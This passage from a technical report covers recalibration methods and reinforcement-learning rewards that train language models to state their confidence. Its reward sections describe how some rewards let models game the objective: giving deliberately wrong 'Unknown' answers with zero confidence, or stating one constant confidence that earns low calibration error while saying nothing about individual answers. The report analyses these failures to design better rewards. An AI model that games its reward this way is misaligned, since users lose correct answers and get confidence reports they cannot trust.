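More bins shrink the first term and increase the second. The derivative of the excess with respect to B is −1/(6B³) + 1/(6n), which is zero when B³ = n, so the best number of bins is the cube root of n. With that many bins, the excess is 1/(4n^(2/3)). Eight times as much data doubles the best number of bins and cuts the excess to a quarter.

The table below applies this to an overconfident model whose log-odds are all twice what they should be, so it predicts 0.84 when the true probability is 0.7. The analyst has 1,000 held-out cases. The ECE column gives the expected result on unlimited new data, with each bin as its own group.

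| Recalibration | Lost resolution | Calibration term | Excess Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0114 | 0.0114 | 0.097 |
| 1 bin | 0.0833 | 0.0003 | 0.0836 | 0.013 |
| 5 bins | 0.0033 | 0.0009 | 0.0042 | 0.023 |
| 10 bins | 0.0008 | 0.0017 | 0.0025 | 0.032 |
| 20 bins | 0.0002 | 0.0033 | 0.0035 | 0.044 |
| 100 bins | 0.00001 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.100 |
| Temperature scaling | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |

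Ten bins, the cube root of 1,000, give the lowest excess Brier score. A single bin and 100 bins both give a worse score than leaving the model unchanged. But calibration error reflects only the noise in the estimated frequencies, so an analyst who chose the number of bins by ECE would choose one. A single bin produces the constant predictor, whose excess Brier score is more than 30 times that of ten bins.

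(With ten cases per bin, a frequency can take only 11 values, so many of the 100 bins end up with the same report. Grouping by report would merge those bins and count part of the noise as lost resolution, but the total would not change.)

Temperature scaling does best here because a temperature of 2 exactly undoes this distortion, and 1,000 cases are plenty to estimate one number. If no temperature could undo the distortion, temperature scaling would leave an error that no amount of data could remove, whereas binning would still approach the truth as n grew.

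In *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, Sun, Song and Hero (2023) prove a general version of this trade-off. They define the risk of a recalibration function as the average squared difference between the new report and the event's true frequency given the old report, and show that it splits into a calibration part and a lost-resolution part. For B equal-sized bins, the calibration part is at most of order B/n, ignoring logarithms. The lost-resolution part is at most 8K²/B², where K limits how fast the event's frequency can rise from one rank to the next. They find that the best number of bins grows as the cube root of n and that the risk falls as n^(−2/3).

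These rates match the even-spread calculation, but the constants in the bounds are loose. In that example K is 1, so the bound on lost resolution is 96 times the actual loss. The theory is therefore a more reliable guide to how the number of bins should grow with the data than to the best number for a given dataset. In simulations, Sun and colleagues found that the risk changed little near its minimum, so using slightly more or fewer bins than the best number raises the risk only a little. An analyst can also try several numbers of bins and compare their Brier scores on fresh cases.

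Some common rules of thumb allow too many bins. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* requires at least ten cases per bin. With 1,000 cases, that rule would allow 100 bins, which did worse in the table than no recalibration.

### When the base rate has changed

Sun and colleagues also study recalibration for a population in which the event has a different base rate but otherwise looks the same. For example, a hospital may use a diagnostic model where the disease is rarer. If the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, events become one fifth as common and non-events 1.8 times as common. A calibrated report of 0.8 should then become

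0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.2) = 0.31.

A simulation of this change used 1,000 labelled cases from the old population and 100 from the new one. It compared four methods: binning on the old cases, binning on the new cases, the base-rate correction alone, and binning on the old cases followed by the correction.

| Method | Calibration part | Lost resolution | Total risk | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
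| Binning on old cases | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 | 0.029 |
| Binning on new cases | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.060 |
| Correction alone | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| Binning on old cases, then correction | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 | 0.013 |

Binning on the new cases gave a much lower calibration error than binning on the old ones, but about twice the Brier score. With 100 cases, the cube-root rule allows only four or five bins. The top bin then holds at least a fifth of all cases, but only a tenth of all cases are events, so many non-events get the same reported probability as the events. The combined method works best because it needs the 100 new cases only to estimate the new base rate.

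### Scaling first, then binning

Another way to reduce the noise is to fit a smooth function before binning. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, divide the held-out data into three parts. They fit a function such as Platt scaling on the first, use the second to choose bins that hold equal numbers of its outputs, and use the third to replace the outputs in each bin with their average. (This Kumar is not the Kumar of the MMCE paper.)

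Histogram binning averages outcomes, whereas this method averages the fitted function's outputs, which vary far less. In a bin from 0.5 to 0.6, the standard deviation is about 0.5 for outcomes and about 0.03 for evenly spread outputs. With 100 cases, the average outcome is typically off by 0.05 and the average output by 0.003. In the overconfident example, with 1,000 cases for each step, temperature scaling followed by 100 bins would have an excess Brier score of about 0.0001, compared with 0.0167 for histogram binning with 100 bins.

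Histogram binning with B bins needs a number of cases proportional to B/ε² to reach a calibration error of ε. Kumar, Liang and Ma prove that their method needs only about B + 1/ε², provided the chosen family of functions contains a well-calibrated one. When they recalibrated a CIFAR-10 classifier on 1,000 cases with 100 bins per class, their method gave a calibration error 35% lower than histogram binning did. Among settings that kept the calibration error to 2% or less, their method's Brier score was 9% lower than histogram binning's.

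They bin at the end mainly to make the calibration error measurable. Smooth methods produce a continuous range of probabilities, so errors of opposite sign can cancel within any bins used to check them. On ImageNet, the calibration error of a network after Platt scaling appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice that with more bins. If the model reports only B distinct values, each bin can hold a single value, so errors at different values can't cancel.

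Binning pools predictions, and Kumar, Liang and Ma prove that, with unlimited data, it never raises the calibration error. They acknowledge that it can raise the Brier score, but prove that the increase is small with many bins. Sun and colleagues add that the method converges quickly only if the family of functions it fits contains the right one, and that otherwise a bias remains.

### Which loss to fit a temperature by

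Analysts usually choose T by minimizing log loss on the held-out cases. Log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any local minimum is the global minimum. It is also strictly proper, so if some temperature yields the true probabilities, that temperature has the lowest expected log loss. Overfitting, the main problem with log loss in training, is a small risk here because T is the only parameter being fitted.

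If no temperature recovers the true probabilities, minimizing log loss may not minimize calibration error. In the two-group example, the slightly high predictor reports 0.95 and 0.25 when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. Both reports are too high, but changing the temperature can't lower both, because it moves them either both toward 0.5 or both away from it.

| Choice of T | Reports | ECE | Log loss |
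|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling, T = 1 | 0.95 and 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.427 |
| Lowest log loss, T = 1.15 | 0.93 and 0.28 | 0.053 | 0.424 |
| Lowest ECE, T = 0.79 | 0.98 and 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.448 |

Fitting by log loss slightly raises the ECE here, while fitting by ECE makes the second report exact but the first more overconfident. Platt scaling can correct both reports because it has an intercept.

*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* cites conflicts of this kind to argue that recalibration should minimize a soft-binned ECE instead. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, sharpening a model's reports lowers log loss while worsening a test of calibration. In its ImageNet example, log loss fell throughout 80 rounds of fitting, but ECE began to rise after round 30 and ended 8% above its round-30 level.

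The paper's own recalibration function uses a small network with 49 parameters to calculate a separate temperature for each case from its margin, the difference between the two highest raw scores. The paper also modifies soft-binned ECE by replacing each absolute gap |x| with √(x² + δ²), which removes the kink at zero. The next table shows the ECE on ImageNet, in percent, for each fitting objective.

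| Function and classifier | Log loss | Brier score | Soft-binned ECE | Smoothed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature, ResNet-50 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 3.16 | 2.12 |
| One temperature, vision transformer | 3.73 | 3.11 | 3.10 | 3.08 |
| Margin-based, ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 1.38 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Margin-based, vision transformer | 3.62 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

With a single temperature, the case for soft-binned ECE is weak. It raised the ResNet's ECE by more than a point, and the smoothed version did no better than log loss. For the transformer, both versions improved on log loss by about 0.6 points, but so did the Brier score, which is strictly proper. The large gains came with the 49-parameter function. Even there, optimizing the Brier score achieved most of the transformer's improvement, although it did worse than log loss on the ResNet. The comparison also uses ECE to measure results, which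 favours objectives that approximate ECE. The paper presents the method as a way to improve reliability, not as the best for every probabilistic score.

The more flexible function can also pool more cases. With two possible answers, the confidence depends only on the margin divided by the temperature, so a temperature proportional to the margin would give every case the same confidence, as mean replacement does. The published ECE figures do not show that this happened, but an objective based on calibration error would not prevent it.

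Using a single temperature for every case limits the damage. For a yes-or-no event, any finite temperature keeps different reports different, so the exact resolution does not change. An extreme temperature can bring all the reports close together, but only near 0.5, or near 1/K for a classifier with K answers. At that temperature, a model that is right 80% of the time on 1,000 classes would be badly underconfident, so its ECE would be high.

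This protection fails when the base rate is one half. In the even-spread example, a very high temperature pushes nearly every report to about 0.5. With 15 bins, these reports fall in the middle bin, so, like a constant report, they have a lower expected ECE on a finite sample than the true probabilities. Choosing the temperature by binned ECE would therefore usually discard most of the information, which choosing it by log loss would avoid.

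### How the methods compare

The largest comparison from 2025 is in *h-calibration*, which tests 20 earlier recalibration methods and its own on 15 image classifiers. The next table gives classwise calibration error, multiplied by 100, for six of them. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers. The soft-binned column gives results for recalibration with the soft-binned ECE loss.

| Dataset and classifier | None | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Temperature | Scaling-binning | Soft-binned | *h-calibration* |
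|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 5.23 | 3.19 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.69 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-32 | 5.16 | 3.41 | 2.62 | 3.25 | 3.21 | 3.36 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 6.10 | 3.97 | 2.91 | 2.47 | 3.32 | 2.31 | 2.47 |
| SVHN, ResNet-152 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 3.00 | 2.62 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 12.99 | 8.76 | 4.61 | 3.50 | 2.88 | 3.38 | 1.50 |
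| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-32 | 15.79 | 8.01 | 4.76 | 3.75 | 3.32 | 3.75 | 3.76 |

No method is best in every case. Histogram binning does worse than temperature scaling in five of the six cases, and the gap is by far the largest on CIFAR-100, where the same held-out data have to cover 100 classes. Soft-binned ECE gives results close to those of temperature scaling except on SVHN, where it leaves the model worse calibrated than it was originally. These figures are all calibration errors, so they don't measure how much resolution each method lost.

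The paper's own method had the lowest top-answer calibration error on seven of the 15 classifiers and the lowest average on all ten top-answer measures. The researchers selected the fitted function separately for top-answer calibration, for other kinds of calibration and for log loss. The best figures for different kinds of measure may therefore come from different recalibrated models, so a user who deploys one model may not get all of them.

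*h-calibration* argues against both usual objectives, claiming that proper scores overfit single outcomes and that binned errors overfit because many different functions bring the error in a given set of bins to zero. Its alternative sorts the predicted probabilities, slides a window of 200 over them, and penalizes the gap between the predicted and actual number of events in each window. With a window of one and squared gaps, this becomes the Brier score. With a window covering all the predictions, it would measure only whether they are right on average, and a constant prediction at the base rate would score perfectly. How closely the objective resembles a proper score therefore depends on the window size. The method also uses only functions that preserve the ranking of the classes.

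The best recalibration method depends on the distortion as well as the amount of data. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) compares recalibration methods on five classifiers that predict which telephone customers will leave. Isotonic regression did best on four of the five. Platt scaling halved the ECE of the worst-calibrated models but slightly worsened one that was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling failed on tree-based models trained with extra weight on the rarer class, whose predicted probabilities clustered at two separate levels. This is probably because the weighting shifts the log-odds toward the rarer class, and temperature scaling has no intercept to shift them back.

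Newer benchmarks cover more recalibration methods. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) tests isotonic regression, Platt scaling and three other methods. *CalArena* (2026) adds extensions of temperature scaling and recalibration functions built from decision trees.

A simple recalibration function can also fit one part of the data at the expense of another. Zollo and colleagues therefore train a second model jointly with the function to reject a chosen share of cases that the function fits badly. They point out that this can lower accuracy. Among cases with a report of 0.7, the system may reject those that are right 99% of the time and keep those that are right 70% of the time, because only the second group matches the report. They consider this acceptable when people need calibrated probabilities more than correct answers.

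## Rewarding language models for the confidence they state

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence after the model produces it, but a language model can also learn to state a more accurate confidence itself. Given a question, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, and its confidence that the answer is right, such as 0.8. A program checks the answer against a known solution, and reinforcement learning makes responses that earn a high reward more likely.

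The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training with it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a right answer the model was sure of. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, this way. Its average confidence on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it still got more than half of them wrong.

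Most experiments of this kind use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

### What different rewards pay for

Suppose a model answers the questions in the two-group example, where its best answers are right 90% of the time in one group and 20% in the other. Unlike a weather forecaster, it can also change the event it reports on, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong. The table shows the average reward per question for four kinds of behaviour.

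| Behaviour | Minus ECE, large batch | Minus absolute gap | Minus Brier score | Correctness minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answers, confidence 0.9 and 0.2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.425 |
| Best answers, always 0.55 | 0 | −0.495 | −0.2475 | 0.3025 |
| Best answers, confidence 1 and 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately wrong answers, confidence 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model rewarded for low ECE can get the maximum reward by always stating its average accuracy. On a finite batch, sampling noise would usually make this constant earn a higher reward than honest confidence in each answer. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) describe the same strategy as a standard example of near-perfect ECE with no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

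There seems to be no published attempt to train a language model with batch ECE as a reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that used rewards based on absolute gaps, log loss, the Brier score and a ranking measure, but none based on batch ECE. GRPO would also need changes to use such a reward, because if every response in a batch received the same ECE, subtracting the group average would leave zero. A designer could instead reward each response for how much it lowers the batch's ECE, but that would reward stating a confidence that offsets calibration errors in other responses, as the forecaster did when she repeated 0.6 while believing 0.8.

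A reward equal to minus the absolute gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) is the improper distance rule from the start of this report. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of 1.

The Brier score is strictly proper, so for any given answer, a model rewarded with the negative Brier score earns the most on average by stating its true confidence. But the model also chooses the answer, and propriety doesn't guarantee that an honest attempt earns more than a deliberately wrong answer. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, the highest possible reward, while an honest attempt with an even chance of success earns −0.25.

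*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) avoids this by training a model to state its confidence in an answer it has already generated. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct. But in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn that training for calibration alone can still harm accuracy, because a model may learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence.

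### RLCR: correctness minus the Brier score

Damani and colleagues propose RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (r − y)².

For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

= p² − (r − p)².

For any answer, the expected reward is highest at r = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Damani and colleagues prove both results in one theorem. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with a stated confidence of 0.5, now earns 0.25 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer still earns at most 0.

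The theorem does not extend to every proper scoring rule. Suppose the reward is λy − S(r, y), where S is a proper loss and λ is the bonus for a right answer. For an honest model, a small increase in p raises the expected reward at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

For the Brier score, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just large enough. For log loss, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no bonus is large enough for the hardest questions. With a bonus of 1, an honest attempt at a question the model has an even chance of getting right earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193, less than giving up earns. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded rule, for which some finite bonus always works.

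One RLCR experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Neither, one or both of the relevant paragraphs were removed, so some questions could not be answered from the text. The table includes two methods that separately estimate the confidence of the correctness-trained model, one with a second language model and one with a linear function of the correctness-trained model's internal state. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is 0.5 when confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

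| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 39.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, second model | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward, linear function | 63.0 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

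RLCR lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 while losing about one point of accuracy. However, a model could achieve much of the improvement in Brier score without distinguishing between questions. The results for the correctness reward match those of a model that always states a confidence of 1. If that model always stated 0.63 instead, its Brier score would fall from 0.37 to 0.233. RLCR's score of 0.21 is slightly better, and its AUROC of 0.69 confirms that its stated confidence carries some information about individual answers.

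On mathematics problems, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.17, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. Its AUROC was 0.67, below the 0.78 of a second model trained to judge the answers. Fine-tuning the model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before applying RLCR raised its AUROC to 0.78, but lowered accuracy on other kinds of question from 50.9% to 43.8%.

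The reward mattered more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty. On HotpotQA, giving the correctness-trained model that instruction lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the instruction had an ECE of 0.09.

### The cost in accuracy

Other groups have retrained models with RLCR, and they disagree about how much accuracy it costs.

| Study and model | Test | Correctness reward only (%) | RLCR (%) |
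|---|---|---|---|
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Big-Math problems | 78.9 | 78.6 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Big-Math problems | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 88.0 | 90.2 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 32.8 |

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found a drop from 56.9% to 54.8% on six mathematics tests with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% with a version of Llama. RLCR was also less well calibrated on their Qwen2.5-7B tests than in the original experiments, with an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.58. Their tests included harder competition problems.

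The theorem rules out a loss of accuracy only for a model that reaches the optimum. Before that, RLCR gives a weaker incentive to improve on hard questions than a correctness reward does. If a model states its true chance of success, p, its expected RLCR reward is p². Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore adds only 0.03, compared with 0.1 under the correctness reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. This may help explain why the loss was large on AIME, a difficult competition, but absent on the easier MATH-500. However, AIME has only 30 problems a year, so sampling noise could account for part of the difference.

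Lee and Lee's own method has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It adds a penalty for a gap between the two confidences when the answer is right, and another for high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.22 to 0.18 and recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the combined reward is no longer proper for the confidence in the answer. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of about 0.58. A reward that favours underconfidence in this way can still improve the calibration of a model that would otherwise be overconfident.

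### When it pays to give up

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid paying for deliberately wrong answers. Let f(r) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence r, and g(r) the reward for a wrong one. They require three things:

- f never falls as confidence rises, and g never rises;
- the true probability earns the highest expected reward;
- a higher chance of being right never lowers the expected reward of an honest model.

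For smooth rewards, the second condition means that a small change in confidence at r = p must not change the expected reward, so the slopes of f and g must satisfy p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. An honest model's expected reward then rises with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), which is smallest at the lowest confidence. The third condition therefore holds if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when the model states the lowest confidence allowed.

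RLCR only just meets this condition, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at a confidence of 0. Subtracting twice the Brier score would not meet it, because a right answer at a confidence of 0 would earn −1. An honest attempt would earn p − 2p(1 − p) on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half.

The same family of rewards arises from the earlier choice between answering and abstaining, where the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above t. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging this score over thresholds always gives a reward that meets the conditions. RLCR's reward is the average that gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t).

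They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with a range of rewards. The next table gives accuracy, in percent, on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness − Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness − log loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
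| Minus Brier score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The pure Brier and pure log loss rewards both brought accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets. Doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts for a model that gives up when its chances are poor. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Log loss reduced accuracy more, which also fits the theory, because it makes giving up worthwhile whenever the chance of success is below about 0.65.

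An incentive to give up did not always lower accuracy. On the Big-Math dataset, doubling the Brier term in the reward left accuracy almost unchanged, even on hard questions, which the model got right only about a third of the time. On DeepMath-103K, another mathematics dataset, the same reward reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every level of difficulty.

Log loss becomes safe with a smaller weight and a limit on extreme confidence. With a weight of 1/ln 202 (about 0.19), the conditions hold for confidences above 1/203. Models trained with this weight were about as accurate as those trained on correctness alone.

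Meeting the conditions does not guarantee full accuracy either. One reward that meets them is r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, where r is the stated confidence. On DeepMath-103K, it led to 33% accuracy on easy questions, compared with 53% for the correctness reward. When an honest model has a low chance of success p, its expected reward is about p²/2, half as much as under RLCR, so this reward gives even less incentive to improve on hard questions.

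### One answer or eight attempts

A single outcome is a noisy target for a probability. GRPO already samples several attempts at each question, so researchers can also compare the stated confidence with the share of those attempts that are right.

With the absolute gap, the best confidence is then the median of that share. If each of eight attempts has a 0.7 chance of success, six or more are right 55% of the time and six or fewer 74% of the time, so the median is 6/8 and the best confidence is 0.75. This is much closer to 0.7 than 1, which is the best confidence when the reward uses a single outcome. With the squared gap, the best confidence is the mean of the share, which is exactly 0.7.

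Ma and colleagues mix the two targets in their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). The confidence reward is

−|r − (½ × share right among eight attempts + ½ × own correctness)|.

The paper's theorem about the best confidence assumes a strictly proper rule. The absolute gap is not strictly proper, so the theorem does not cover this reward, which favours overconfidence in some cases and underconfidence in others. When the model cannot tell whether a particular attempt succeeded, the best confidence is about 0.81 if the true chance of success is 0.7, and about 0.19 if it is 0.3. In the first case, stating 0.81 gives an expected gap of 0.205, compared with 0.237 for honestly stating 0.7. If the model knows that its answer is right, on a question it solves 70% of the time, the best confidence is 0.875 instead of 1.

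DCPO also uses the correctness reward to adjust only the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward to adjust only the stated confidence. The confidence reward therefore does not encourage the model to give deliberately wrong answers just because it can easily state low confidence in them.

Ma and colleagues justify the separation with a proof that, for an overconfident model, the directions that improve accuracy and calibration conflict. But they treat accuracy as fixed when they derive the direction that improves calibration. If a model turned one in a hundred of its attempts from wrong to right, its accuracy would rise by one percentage point and its average confidence by at most one point, because confidence ranges from 0 to 1. Improving accuracy in this way therefore cannot widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. The experiments are stronger evidence for the separation than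 the proof. The next table gives averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8 | 0.128 |
| DCPO, share of attempts as the only target | 60.5 | 0.209 |
| DCPO, own correctness as the only target | 58.7 | 0.138 |
| DCPO without separate signals | 57.3 | 0.258 |

DCPO's ECE is close to RLCR's, and its main advantage is accuracy. The correctness-trained model reached 60.4% accuracy when it did not have to state a confidence. Removing the separation doubled the ECE.

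Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) also give the answer and the confidence separate signals in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*. They compare confidence rewards only among attempts that were all right or all wrong, because successful and failed attempts have different expected rewards. Their method performed about as well as RLCR in accuracy and ECE, so separate signals are a workable alternative to RLCR's combined reward, though not clearly a better one.

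*CALIBER* trains a model to state one confidence before its reasoning and another after its answer. Finlay and colleagues use squared error for both, training the early confidence on the share of attempts that are correct and the later one on whether that answer is correct. The choice of target matters more for the later confidence, because the share of correct attempts doesn't describe that particular answer. For the early confidence, both targets have the same average, so the same confidence is best for either, and the share is less noisy.

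For example, suppose a model solves a question half the time and, after each attempt, can tell whether its solution is 90% or 10% likely to be right. If its confidence must match the share of eight attempts that are right, the best values are 0.55 for the likely solutions and 0.45 for the unlikely ones, because the other seven attempts are each right half the time on average. The confidence is then almost no help in deciding which solutions to trust.

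To test the choice, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. On Big-Math problems, the swap raised the ECE of the later confidence from 0.022 to 0.087 in the 30B model but lowered it slightly in the 7B model, from 0.028 to 0.024. On three datasets unlike the training data, the swapped version had a higher ECE in all six comparisons and a higher Brier score in five.

Using the share lost less information than the example suggests. A version that trained only a later confidence on the share had an AUROC of 0.793 in the 7B model, above RLCR's 0.753. A model can get a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones, which the share does reward.

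### Low calibration error without separation

These experiments also include the clearest case of stated confidence that has a low ECE but carries no useful information. Finlay and colleagues trained a model with a simplified version of an earlier method, CoCA, in which the model states only an early confidence, trained on the share of its attempts that are right. The table gives results on the Big-Math problems. Its last column is the Brier score each model would get if it always stated a confidence equal to its accuracy.

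| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified CoCA, 30B | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| RLCR, 30B | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.110 | 0.144 |
| *CALIBER*, 30B | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.115 | 0.150 |
| Simplified CoCA, 7B | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.151 | 0.159 |
| RLCR, 7B | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| *CALIBER*, 7B | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.130 | 0.172 |

At 30B, CoCA's AUROC is almost exactly that of random guessing, and its Brier score is within 0.001 of the constant's. Yet at both sizes CoCA has a lower ECE than RLCR, despite having a worse Brier score and AUROC. Finlay and colleagues used ECE and AUROC on this same test to choose which saved version of each model to report, so all the figures may be slightly flattering.

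CoCA's reward is based on the squared gap, so it did not reward pooling. Finlay and colleagues found a likely cause of the pooling while developing their own method. GRPO trains a model using differences in reward between attempts at the same question. If the model states nearly the same early confidence on every attempt, and the target is also the same, the rewards hardly differ and the model has little to learn from. The early confidences collapsed to a handful of values and did not recover. Training the early confidence alone for the first 100 to 400 steps prevented this.

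*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracked models trained with RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, and found that Brier score and ECE improved during training while AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, got worse. The models sampled few distinct confidence values on each question, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce values that a model samples. An overconfident model can then improve its Brier score by lowering its confidence everywhere, even as its AUROC falls. Fine-tuning the models before reinforcement learning, so that they sampled about twice as many distinct values, gave better results on all three measures without reducing accuracy.

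Models with similar ECEs can also differ greatly in separation. On the 2025 AIME problems, Ma and colleagues report an ECE of 0.134 for RLCR and 0.130 for DCPO, but AUROCs of 0.621 and 0.951. These AUROCs are imprecise because they come from 30 problems with four attempts at each, but the difference between them is far larger than the 0.004 between the ECEs.

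## How to report and check a calibration result

A claim of good calibration usually comes with an ECE and an accuracy, but a model that gives every answer the same confidence can do well on both. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend first choosing a proper score, preferably the one the model was trained on, and reporting it with its calibration term. They also recommend plotting how often the model assigns each confidence level. A fuller procedure adds a baseline, a ranking measure and an estimate of what chance alone would produce.

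| What to report | Failure it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score or log loss | Reports further from the truth than a rival's on the same events | Whether a bad score comes from hard questions or bad reports |
| Improvement over always stating the accuracy | Confidence that adds nothing to knowing the accuracy | How much better the reports could have been |
| Calibration term | Reports that a user can't take at face value | Pooling |
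| Resolution | Pooling, and confidence unrelated to the outcome | Wrong levels of confidence, and differences among cases with the same report |
| Distribution of reports | A model that uses only one or two values | Whether the spread of values is justified |
| Area under the ROC curve | Wrong answers that get as much confidence as right ones | The level of confidence |
| ECE, with bins, sample size and chance level | The typical gap, and whether noise could explain it | Pooling |

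All of these need fresh cases, and every model should face the same questions. The treatment of refusals also matters. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal on a four-choice question as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions.

### The score and its baseline

A proper score alone can't distinguish hard questions from poor reports. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates this with a Brier score of 0.15.

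A model's Brier score can be judged against that of a constant predictor, which always states the model's accuracy as its confidence. For accuracy a, the constant predictor's Brier score is a(1 − a), which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.25 at 50%. A score of 0.15 is therefore worse than the constant predictor's for a model with 90% accuracy, but much better for a model with 50% accuracy.

By Murphy's decomposition, a model's improvement in Brier score over a constant forecast of its own accuracy equals its resolution minus its calibration term. The improvement is positive only if the model gains more by separating cases than it loses through wrong levels of confidence. This comparison also identifies a model that deliberately gives wrong answers with zero confidence. Its Brier score is perfect, but its accuracy is zero, so the constant forecast scores the same and the improvement is zero.

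Sampling noise inflates the estimates of both the calibration term and resolution. In the even-spread example, with 1,000 cases and ten bins, an honest predictor has an estimated calibration term of about 0.0017 instead of zero, and its estimated resolution is too high by nearly as much. The two errors largely cancel in the improvement, so the improvement is safer to compare.

### The area under the ROC curve

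The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every cut-off. The area under this curve is the AUROC of the earlier sections. It equals the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half.

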